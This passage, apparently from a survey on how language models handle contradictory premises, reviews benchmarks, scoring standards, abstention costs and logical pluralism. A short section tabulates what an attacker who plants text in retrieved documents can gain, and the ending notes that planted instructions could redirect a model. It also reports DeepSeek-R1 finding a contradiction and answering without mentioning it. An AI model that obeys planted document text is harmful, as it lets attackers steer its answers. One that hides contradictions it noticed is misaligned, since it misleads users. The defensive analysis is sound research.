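| Model | Type | Answered "Indeterminate" | 95% interval | Problems |
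|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss:20b | reasoning | 72.5% | 57–84% | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | reasoning | 72.5% | 57–84% | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | reasoning | 52.5% | 38–67% | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | reasoning | 42.5% | 29–58% | 40 |
| Gemma 4 12B (reasoning version) | reasoning | 7.5% | 3–20% | 40 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | instruction-tuned | 0.3% | 0–2% | 320 |
| Gemma 3 27B | instruction-tuned | 0.0% | 0–1% | 320 |
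| Five smaller models | instruction-tuned | 0.0% each | 0–9% | 40 each |

The intervals for the first three models overlap, so the test doesn't establish which of them is best. The gap between the best reasoning models and the instruction-tuned ones is much too large to be due to chance.

Scoring by classical logic would reverse that gap. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement (the principle of explosion), so "True" and "False" are both right. All 320 of Gemma 3 27B's answers were one or the other, so it would score 100%, while gpt-oss:20b would score 27.5%.

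One can also defend the answer "True" without accepting explosion. Nothing in the premises counts directly against the end of the chain, so its label is "true" in a paraconsistent logic that allows modus ponens. The label is the same under argued consequence, since no consistent subset of the premises entails its negation. "Indeterminate" is right if a conclusion has to follow from every maximal consistent subset. A user would still want to know about the conflict, which the answer "True" alone doesn't reveal. But the prompt had no rule for conflicts and allowed only one word as the final answer.

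The zeros could also come from models answering "True" regardless of the input. In the two other kinds of problem, the right answer is always "True". Gemma 3 27B got all of those right and all of the contradictory ones wrong, as would a program that always printed "True". Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they would need balanced labels and varied prompts to rule this out. They also limited the instruction-tuned models to 128 tokens of output but allowed the reasoning models thousands, which may explain some of the gap between the two groups.

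### Tests with a label for contradictions

Lin and colleagues described a map of fictional places by giving each place's position relative to the next, such as five units east and two north. With *n* places, *n* − 1 such statements fix the whole map, so one more can contradict the rest. The models had to give the direction from one place to another, or answer "INCONSISTENT" if the information conflicted. All 380 test questions had contradictory information.

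The researchers had also tested the models on a consistent map described in the same way. The middle column shows their error rates there.

| Model | Errors on the consistent map (east-west / north-south) | Contradictions reported |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.0% / 3.2% | 98.9% |
| o1-mini | 6.3% / 6.3% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.7% / 26.2% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.3% / 73.9% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% / 72.2% | 15.0% |

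GPT-4o scored only 15% even though the prompt offered it the answer. It couldn't work out directions on an ordinary map of this kind, so it had little chance of noticing that the distances didn't add up. Its score probably reflects its spatial arithmetic more than how it treats contradictions it has found. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the two best models in Islam and colleagues' test, reported only 31.1% of the contradictions in this one, although this prompt mentioned contradictions and theirs didn't.

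The high scores are also limited evidence, because a program that always answered "INCONSISTENT" would score 100%, and the researchers report no results for consistent maps where that answer was allowed. All 380 questions may concern a single map, since 20 places have exactly 380 ordered pairs. If so, they provide much less evidence than 380 separate contradictions would.

An older test does mix contradictory and ordinary items. Tian, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI*, used four equally common labels:

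- Entailment: the statement follows from the premises and its negation doesn't.
- Contradiction: the negation follows and the statement doesn't.
- Neutral: neither follows.
- Paradox: both follow.

Under classical logic, these definitions would make every statement a paradox if any one statement were a paradox. Tian and colleagues avoid this by reasoning only from cause to effect, which in practice means applying rules forwards. Their method would label A and C in the valve report "entailment", B "paradox" and D "neutral". These labels match the paraconsistent row with modus ponens, although the paper doesn't present them as a paraconsistent logic. A developer who also allowed modus tollens would label A a paradox too, so a test needs a definition of "conflicting" as well as a label for it.

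The best model in 2021, RoBERTa, scored 68.3%, and people averaged 77.5%. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the "paradox" label is still useful because it separates conflicting evidence from missing evidence. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) makes a similar distinction for tests in which people judge whether one sentence supports another. An annotator may choose "neutral" because there are strong reasons on both sides or on neither. Models could separate the categories much better when these two cases had different labels.

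Some tests require a model to resolve conflicts in its input. The reasoning tasks in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* each have one correct answer. To create some of the inferential conflicts, the researchers added one or two disruptive statements to a logic problem, and two people then decided on the new label. Others present two chains of medical reasoning, only one of which reaches the right diagnosis. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 42% and 45% on inferential conflicts. A model trained to abstain whenever it found a conflict would do badly on the medical items, even though its training had succeeded.

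### Conflicts that models find but don't report

A model can recognise a contradiction and still give an ordinary answer. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens, using 1,200 flawed mathematics problems written for the study. Half contain contradictory information, and the others include a mistaken partial or complete solution. Each has a second version that adds the instruction "Check if there are any errors in the question's premises before answering". An automated judge recorded whether the model's response identified the flaw.

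| Model | Flaws reported without the instruction | Flaws reported with it |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |

Although o4-mini reported nearly every contradictory map, it reported only 4% of these flaws when it wasn't asked about them. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the problems are different, but asking about the flaws made a large difference even within this test.

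One problem states that Mariah used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but also that she used 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 identified this contradiction in its reasoning and returned to it several times. It then guessed that the fraction was a distraction, used 182 yards, and gave a total of 364 yards without mentioning the contradiction. A test that scores only final answers would not distinguish this response from one that missed the contradiction entirely. Li and colleagues used the correct versions of their problems to compare response lengths, but they don't report how often models found fault with those versions. Some of the improvement with the instruction could therefore come from models flagging errors more often in all problems, including correct ones.

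In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) did measure false alarms, and they tested newer models. They used US tax cases in which the model had to calculate what someone owed, or return nothing if the facts didn't determine the answer. They made 108 contradictory cases by adding a conflicting sentence to each. In one, Alice and Bob file their taxes both jointly and separately in the same year. In a separate request, they gave the same model the same case and asked whether the facts were consistent, incomplete or contradictory.

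| Model | Abstained while solving contradictory cases | Reported the contradiction when checking | Reported a contradiction in ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 14.8% | 75.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.2% | 77.2% | 4.4% |

GPT-5 mini calculated a tax of $6,621 for Alice, the same amount as in the original case. When asked to check the facts, it correctly identified the two conflicting statements. Claude's higher rate of abstention is hard to interpret because Claude ran without extended reasoning, got only 17.9% of the ordinary cases right, and abstained on 16.5% of them.

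These results show that the models could find most of the contradictions, but not why they failed to abstain while solving. As Sadowski and Chudziak describe it, the prompt included an instruction to abstain if the facts didn't determine the answer, but no rule for contradictory facts. A model could choose the likelier filing status and calculate the tax, and the answer format left no room for a warning. A third condition, with an explicit instruction to abstain on contradictions while solving, would show how much of the gap comes from this ambiguity.

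The researchers found a simple remedy that works whatever the cause, which is to discard the calculated tax whenever the separate check flags a contradiction. With this rule, the models abstained on 71–83% of the contradictory cases, and accuracy on ordinary cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points.

The results here also depend on how strictly a reader interprets the facts. The four models that were accurate on ordinary cases reported 95–97% of conflicts about filing status but only 30–59% of conflicts between having a child and having no dependents. A child counts as a dependent only if it meets tests of age, residence and support, so the second pair may not be a contradiction, and the models were probably right not to report some of these cases. The models also reported missing information in about 80% of the ordinary cases, often with some justification, since the descriptions leave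 out details such as age. If the researchers had counted all of these reports as false alarms, the check would have looked useless.

*Silent Arbitration* (2026) reports a similar gap for conflicting instructions. When asked directly whether two assigned personas were compatible, models raised the conflict in 96% of responses, but they mentioned any tension in only half of responses when doing a task under those personas.

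None of the models in these tests is among the strongest of late 2026, so the rates may be out of date. The gap between solving and checking is still worth measuring in any new model, because a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

### A procedure for testing

The problems with these tests suggest the following procedure:

1. State the rule in the prompt. Tell the model what "conflicting", "unknown" and any other labels mean and what to do when premises conflict. Then run a second version without the rule. The first version measures whether the model can apply the standard, and the second measures what it does when a user pastes in a report without comment.
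2. Pair each contradictory problem with a consistent one of similar length and wording. In the valve report, a developer can replace "the tank is not draining" with "the heater is not on", which keeps the word "not". The right answers across the whole test should also be balanced, so that no single answer scores well.
3. Ask separately whether the premises conflict, which premises are involved, and what the answer to the original question is. Use separate conversations, because asking about a conflict may prompt the model to look for one in the next question. For the valve report, the model has to name the valve reading, the manual's rule and the tank reading.
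4. Ask about statements the conflict doesn't affect. A model that won't confirm that the pump is on has become too cautious, and one that concludes anything about the alarm has probably either guessed or exploited the contradiction.
5. Vary the position of the contradiction and the number of steps needed to find it. In Islam and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 90% of the problems when the contradiction came last and 55% when it came first. DeepSeek-R1 14B did better when it came first. Document order matters in summaries too. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised documents about different things with the same name, the first document had 69% of the measured influence on the result, according to *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*.
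6. Report false alarms beside detections, with an interval for each. *ConflictScore* gives separate accuracy figures for items with and without a conflict, which were 90% and 96% when GPT-5.4-mini did the scoring.

False alarms matter because most real documents are probably consistent. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 tax cases contain a contradiction. With GPT-5 mini's rates, the check would flag about 39 of those 50 and about 52 of the 950 consistent cases, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 91 ordinary cases, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

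### A worked score sheet

Suppose a developer's rule is to answer "conflicting" if one consistent part of the report supports a statement and another part supports its negation, and otherwise to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" as usual. In the consistent version of the report, the sentence about the heater replaces the tank reading. The answers below come from two imaginary models.

| Report | Question | Right answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
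|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Do the premises conflict? | yes | yes | yes |
| Contradictory | Which premises? | valve reading, rule, tank reading | all four (wrong) | the right three |
| Contradictory | Is the valve open? | conflicting | conflicting | true (wrong) |
| Contradictory | Is the tank draining? | conflicting | conflicting | true (wrong) |
| Contradictory | Is the pump on? | true | conflicting (wrong) | true |
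| Contradictory | Is the alarm sounding? | unknown | conflicting (wrong) | unknown |
| Consistent | Do the premises conflict? | no | yes (wrong) | no |
| Consistent | Is the valve open? | true | conflicting (wrong) | true |
| Consistent | Is the tank draining? | true | conflicting (wrong) | true |
| Consistent | Is the pump on? | true | conflicting (wrong) | true |
| Consistent | Is the alarm sounding? | unknown | conflicting (wrong) | unknown |

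The developer then adds up the results by type:

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| False alarms | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Conflicts located | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Right answers about statements in conflict | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Right answers about other statements in the contradictory report | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Right answers about the consistent report | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

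Both models detect the conflict and get two of the four statements in the contradictory report right, so a test that reported only those figures would rank them equally. If "conflicting" and "unknown" both count as abstaining, Model 1 would score 100% on the contradictory report under the abstention rule and Model 2 would score 25%. But Model 1 calls everything conflicting, so an operator would learn nothing from it. Model 2 interprets the report correctly but doesn't take the conflict into account when it answers, much like the models that calculated Alice's tax. A separate check before each answer might fix Model 2 but wouldn't help Model 1, which needs training on consistent reports.

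## Finding evidence that favours one standard over another

The developer's own rule determined the right answers on that score sheet, so the results can't show whether the rule is good. A model trained to withhold every answer about a contradictory report will usually score well on a test that rewards withholding and poorly on one that rewards confirming that the pump is on. Using human graders doesn't avoid the problem, because they apply their own norms.

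Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, scored the same answers under modern logic, which allows empty classes, and traditional logic, which doesn't. They used the 24 forms of syllogism discussed earlier, nine of which are valid only under traditional logic. GPT-5 accepted only the other 15, so it scored 100% under modern logic and 62.5% under traditional logic. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, accepted all 24 in English, so it scored 62.5% under modern logic and 100% under traditional logic. All 24 forms are valid under traditional logic, so a program that always printed "valid" would have matched the small model.

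Training can also change the norm a model follows without anyone intending it. On English items about things that exist, Qwen3-8B scored 85.5% under traditional logic and 69.6% under modern logic. With its reasoning mode on, it scored 64.8% under traditional logic and 97.7% under modern logic. These scores show only that the model changed conventions, though Zang and colleagues describe the change as progress towards rigour. A developer whose users assume that classes have members would consider it a decline.

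The same circularity can go unnoticed in consistency measures. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) rewrites rules in logically equivalent forms and counts how often a model's answer changes. In classical logic, "if the valve is open, the tank drains" is equivalent to "if the tank isn't draining, the valve is shut". The two aren't equivalent if the rule is a default, or in a paraconsistent logic that lacks modus tollens. A model that sensibly reads the rule as a default could therefore score badly on consistency.

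*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) is the closest published comparison of logics. It compares first-order logic with three logics that have built-in rules about obligation. A language model translated 103 short arguments, many of them about medical ethics, into formulas, and the theorem prover Isabelle tried to prove each conclusion. If the proof failed, the model could revise its explanation up to three times. The best result, 77.7%, came from GPT-4o with the logic KD, in which whatever is obligatory is also permitted. First-order logic did best on commonsense arguments.

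The experiment counted a proof in the chosen logic as a success, so a logic that permits more inferences has an advantage whether or not those inferences are good. A logic in which everything followed from everything would score 100%. The program also checked that the premises were consistent before looking for a proof, so the experiment doesn't show how any of these logics handles contradictory premises.

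### Measures that don't depend on the standard

The most useful measure is whether the answers turn out to be true. An engineer can inspect the valve, just as forecasters can wait for an event. This doesn't work for suppositions, because there is nothing to inspect when a user asks what would follow if all four premises were true. Those answers have to be checked with a proof checker, using a logic that the user must choose.

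A developer can also measure whether a model identifies the faulty premise. Solvers only help with part of this. In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters learned to detect contradictory premises by running the same pair of solver tests that a classical labeller can use. The tests show that the premises conflict, but only outside information can show that the valve indicator is broken. *RPCBench* (2026), a test of recommendation systems, labels whether the user's request contradicts itself, the user's history, the product information, or the current state of the system. A developer can use labels like these to give partial credit to a model that correctly locates the conflict.

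The test should include some false premises that contradict nothing. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for the total price of 14 items without giving the price of each. The model answered that it couldn't determine the total when the question included the fact that the seller was born in Ohio, but it answered $42 without comment when the question included an invented price of $3. No consistency norm would rule out the second answer, because the invented price is compatible with everything else. If training on contradictions also improves results on such problems, the model has probably become more likely to question premises in general.

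When contradictions are rare, a small loss of accuracy on consistent problems can cancel a large gain on contradictory ones. If 50 of every 1,000 documents contain a contradiction, losing one percentage point of accuracy on the other 950 adds 9.5 errors, which is as many as a 19-point gain on the contradictory documents would remove.

The last measure is resistance to manipulation. Suppose an attacker can add text to the documents a model reads. What they can achieve depends on the standard:

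| Standard | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Classical logic with no consistency check | Any contradiction | A proof of any statement |
| Halting or abstention rule | Any contradiction | No useful answers about the whole report |
| Paraconsistent logic | A sentence that contradicts a particular statement | Doubt about that statement and whatever depends on it |
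| Largest consistent set of documents | More documents that agree with each other than the honest sources have | Acceptance of a false claim |
| Ranked sources | Control of a trusted source | Acceptance of a false claim |

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses the largest set of documents that don't contradict each other. It proves that, under certain conditions, the chance of a malicious document being in that set becomes very small when there are many documents. The method is a poor defence against someone who can publish a hundred matching web pages. The halting and abstention rules never lead a model to accept the attacker's claim, but a single planted sentence can stop the model from answering.

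### The cost of wrong and withheld answers

Suppose an operator asks ten questions about a report, and a contradiction affects two of them. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 5 because somebody acts on it. A withheld answer carries a penalty of 1 because somebody has to check, and a right answer carries no penalty.

A model that halts withholds all ten answers, which costs 10. (An operator who takes the halting rule's "false" literally will instead pay 5 for each statement that is in fact true.) A model that contains the contradiction withholds two answers and gives the other eight. If each of those has a probability *e* of being wrong, the expected cost is

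2 + 8 × 5 × *e* = 2 + 40*e*.

Halting has the lower expected loss only if 2 + 40*e* is greater than 10, that is, if *e* exceeds 0.2. Containing the contradiction has an expected loss of 2.8 when the error rate is 2% and 14 when it is 30%. The break-even point doesn't depend on the number of questions, because each answer is worth giving when its expected loss, 5*e*, is less than the loss of 1 from withholding it.

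The same calculation applies to the questions that the contradiction does affect. With the error rates used earlier for the valve report, the probability that the valve is open is 0.69, and the probability that the tank isn't draining is 0.89. The expected loss is 5 × 0.31 = 1.55 for answering "open" and 5 × 0.11 = 0.55 for answering "not draining". The model should therefore withhold the first answer and give the second, which a rule that treats every disputed statement alike can't do.

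A contradiction can also raise *e* for the other answers, because it may be a sign that the source is unreliable. Suppose 90% of inspectors are careful and get 2% of their statements wrong, while the rest are careless and get 30% wrong. Suppose 5% of careful reports contain a contradiction, compared with 50% of careless ones. Before anyone finds a contradiction, the expected error rate is 4.8%. Finding one raises the probability that the inspector is careless from 10% to 53%, and the error rate for the remaining statements to about 17%, which is still below the break-even point. If a second report by the same inspector also contains a contradiction, the error rate rises to about 28% and halting becomes the better policy.

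This reasoning applies only when the statements come from the same source. In the valve report, the indicator and the gauge are separate instruments, and a fault in either gives little reason to doubt the pump sensor. The developer can measure the effect by comparing the accuracy of undisputed statements in documents with and without contradictions.

With these penalties, a model should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. Models don't necessarily choose a suitable threshold on their own. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold in the prompt, along with a matching penalty, such as losing 9 points for a wrong answer when the threshold is 90%.

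*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to follow such thresholds. If the threshold is *p*, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*p*/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.8 the penalty is 4, which gives the same differences between outcomes as the operator's costs. Earlier attempts had failed, mainly because the training method rescaled the rewards within each group of answers, which removed most of the difference between thresholds.

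As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter version abstained on 49% of questions, up from 19%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the requested 90%. The eight benchmarks cover mathematics, science and general knowledge and don't test contradictory premises. The results do suggest that developers can let users decide how much errors matter and needn't build that into the consistency norm.

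### Whether more consistent models are more useful

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning with Logic*, studied models that compare two things, such as two summaries of an article. They measured three kinds of consistency:

- Transitivity: the model's choices among five items contain no loops.
- Order consistency, which they call commutativity: the model makes the same choice when the two items swap places in the prompt.
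- Negation consistency: asking which item is worse gives the opposite answer to asking which is better.

An experiment with the REPAIR method compared three copies of Llama 3 8B. The first was trained on human comparisons of summaries, with 10% of the labels reversed at random to simulate mistakes. The second was trained on comparisons that REPAIR generated from a ranking by wins and losses. The third also saw questions about which summary was worse. All figures are percentages.

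| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Order consistency | Negation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| Noisy labels | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Repaired labels | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| Repaired labels and negated questions | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

Most of the improvement in transitivity and order consistency came from ordinary training on the noisy labels. Repairing the labels improved both a little further but didn't bring the model closer to human judgements. The repaired dataset was also twice as large. When Liu and colleagues reduced it to the original size, consistency still improved on all three measures, but agreement with human judgements was 69.1%, compared with 71.3% after training on the noisy labels.

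They also tested whether consistency helps a sorting program that uses a model to compare documents two at a time. The correlation between its rankings and the reference rankings rose from 0.581 with noisy labels to 0.610 with repaired ones. This is the most relevant result because the program's output is useful in itself. However, the reference rankings came from GPT-3.5, so the gain shows closer agreement with another model but not necessarily better rankings.

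The gain may also be partly chance. The test set contained 200 items, and results varied between the paper's experiments. For the model trained on noisy summary labels, order consistency is 88.4% in one table and 79.6% in another. That gap is much larger than the change that repairing the labels produced in the first table. A comparison of five models is also inconclusive, because Mistral 7B had the second-highest transitivity but produced the worst rankings.

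Even if the gain is real, it doesn't favour a particular logic. All the standards can forbid loops in a ranking, and a sorting program needs comparisons without loops whatever logic its developer prefers. None of the three measures concerns what to conclude from contradictory premises. The researchers resolved conflicts between human labels by counting wins and losses, which is a reasonable way to clean data but doesn't show how a model should answer questions about the valve.

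### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained one model on several standards for contradictory premises and compared the results on neutral measures. The transfer results for the halting rule don't fill this gap, because Bao and colleagues didn't train a matching model on any other rule. A suitable experiment could work as follows:

1. Write a program that simulates plants. It chooses the true state of each valve, tank, pump and alarm, gives each instrument an error rate, and writes reports from the readings. Because the program records the truth, the developer can mark the answers without choosing a logic.
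2. Train copies of one base model on the same reports, changing only the labels on the contradictory ones. One copy learns to withhold every answer about such a report, and another to withhold only the disputed answers. A third learns to trust the more reliable instrument, an approach that the survey *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2025) suggests for getting more accurate answers. A control copy gets random labels on the contradictory reports.
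3. Give every copy the same answer options. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that merely adding an "Unknown" option makes models abstain more, and that replacing the word with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" doesn't change the effect.
4. Repeat each training run with several random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples.
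5. Before training, publish the main outcome, the costs of wrong and withheld answers, and the method of analysis. Otherwise the developer could try several cost ratios and report the one that favours a preferred standard.

The test also needs enough questions on which the standards disagree. *Using ASP(Q) to Handle Inconsistent Prioritized Data* (2026) compared three ways of choosing the best repair for an inconsistent database and found that they often gave the same answers. If two standards differ on only a tenth of the questions, even a large advantage on those questions will barely change the overall score.

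The prompt shouldn't include a rule for conflicts, since that would contradict how some of the copies were trained. A separate test can include one to show whether a model trained on one standard can still follow another. The prompt in *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) is a good template for this test, because it specifies classical truth values and has one label for statements that the conditions leave open and another for conditions that nothing can satisfy.

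Small differences require many questions. Suppose one copy gives acceptable answers 80% of the time and another 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions for each copy is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900.

The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the chance of detection, and the products measure the random variation in each score. With 40 questions, the number Islam and colleagues used for most models, a test could reliably distinguish a score of 80% from a lower score only if the lower one was about 52% or less.

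Asking every copy the same questions reduces the number required, because the comparison then depends only on the questions where two copies get different results. If their results differ on 15% of the questions, about 470 questions are enough. Comparing five standards with each other requires more questions, because there are ten pairs. With a common correction for multiple comparisons, the number rises to about 1,530 for each copy if every copy is asked separate questions.

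These figures assume that each question comes from a different report. Ninety reports with ten questions each provide less information than 900 reports with one question each, since a model that misreads a report may get all ten wrong. Adding questions also can't make up for too few training runs. If two runs on identical labels differ by five points, a five-point difference between standards is weak evidence that one is better.

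### One logic or several

A developer who ran this experiment would learn which standard works best for plant reports. Some philosophers think one logic is correct for every subject, and others think the right logic depends on the purpose.

Many on both sides now treat logic somewhat like a science. Hjortland's *What counts as evidence for a logical theory?* calls this view anti-exceptionalism. On this view, logical principles aren't self-evident, and people should choose between logics by abduction, which means accepting the theory that best explains the evidence. Common criteria include simplicity, strength, fit with the data and usefulness in other fields.

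This method hasn't produced agreement. Timothy Williamson uses it to defend classical logic, which is simple and strong and has served mathematics and science well. Graham Priest uses it to defend a paraconsistent logic, which he thinks deals better with paradoxes such as the liar sentence. They disagree about what a logical theory is for and how much each criterion should count. A developer can fix the purpose and the weights in advance, which philosophers can't easily do. The weights of 5 and 1 are an example, but the result they give holds only for the chosen purpose.

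Rudolf Carnap argued in the 1930s that a logic is correct only relative to a language, and that people are free to choose the language. According to PhilPapers' summary of this view, there is no neutral standpoint from which to choose. This principle of tolerance suits a developer who wants Lean for proofs and something else for reports, but it doesn't help anyone decide which choice leads to fewer accidents.

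In JC Beall and Greg Restall's more recent version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Pluralism*, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case where its premises are. They argue that "case" can mean several things. If cases are complete and consistent, this definition gives classical logic. If some cases are inconsistent, it gives a paraconsistent logic, and if some are incomplete, it can give intuitionistic logic. On their view, "the alarm is sounding" follows from the valve report in one sense of "follows" and not in another, and neither answer is a mistake.

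Critics reply that "every case" should mean every case of any kind, so only arguments that all the logics accept are really valid. Beall and Restall answer that this standard might leave almost no valid arguments except "A, therefore A". Priest thinks more would remain, such as the inference from "P and Q" to P, because the meaning of "and" guarantees it.

Another objection is that pluralism collapses. Suppose someone knows that certain premises are true, and an argument from them is valid in one correct logic but not in another. Validity in the first logic guarantees that the conclusion is true, so the person has no reason to withhold belief, and the stronger logic always seems to determine what to believe. Stei (2017), in *Rivalry, Normativity, and the Collapse of Logical Pluralism*, argues that a general version of this objection threatens many other kinds of pluralism.

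The collapse argument has little force for contradictory documents because it requires someone to know that the premises are true. Unless some contradictions are true, nobody can know that everything in the valve report is true. A developer can therefore accept classical logic as the correct account of what true premises guarantee and still use another method to work out what an unreliable report supports.

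### Switching between standards

If each task has its own standard, the model needs a rule for switching between standards when a conversation mixes tasks. An engineer may paste in the valve report, ask what would follow if every line were true, and then ask whether to send someone to the plant. These two questions need different standards. Supporters of a single logic can fairly object that the switching rule is itself a standard for every task, and that nobody has tested it.

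Models also reuse conclusions from one task in another. If a model infers by default that the tank is draining and then uses this as a premise in a strict proof, the proof can be valid but its conclusion wrong. Using a single logic makes this mistake less likely. A developer who uses several logics has to label each conclusion with the standard and premises used to reach it.

The best evidence on switching between standards comes from *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026). It gave six models the same facts under three rules for missing information: open-world (unknown), closed-world (false), and a mixed rule that applies the closed-world rule only to listed kinds of fact. A model got credit for a scenario only if it was right under all three rules. On the 192 scenarios where the rule changes the answer, scores ranged from 18.2% for Llama 4 Scout to 99.3% for Llama 4 Maverick.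 DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of all individual questions correctly but got credit for only 77.4% of these scenarios. It typically erred by answering "unknown" when the stated rule made the answer "false".

Using two rules within one problem caused different errors. In another test, one source was complete for certain facts and the other was incomplete. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly treated information missing from the incomplete source as false in about 30% of the relevant cases. Llama 4 Maverick never did, so a language model can avoid this error.

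The prompts in Belardinelli and colleagues' tests always stated the rule, and the researchers excluded questions where a derived conclusion conflicted with a stated fact. Recognising which rule applies is probably harder than applying a stated one. In the study of syllogisms, Gemini 3 Pro Preview followed modern logic on half of the English items and traditional logic on the other half. The halves differed only in whether the things they mentioned existed, and neither logic justifies switching for that reason.

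Whether the model should switch standards between tasks depends on how often it chooses the wrong one. Suppose the average loss per question is 0.3 under the right standard for a task, 1.0 under the wrong one, and 0.5 under a single compromise standard used for every task. Switching then gives a lower average loss only if the model chooses wrongly on fewer than about 29% of tasks. The developer can avoid some of these errors by letting the user or the surrounding program state the standard. Text inside the documents shouldn't be able to change the standard, because an attacker could then plant an instruction to treat the valve report as fiction.
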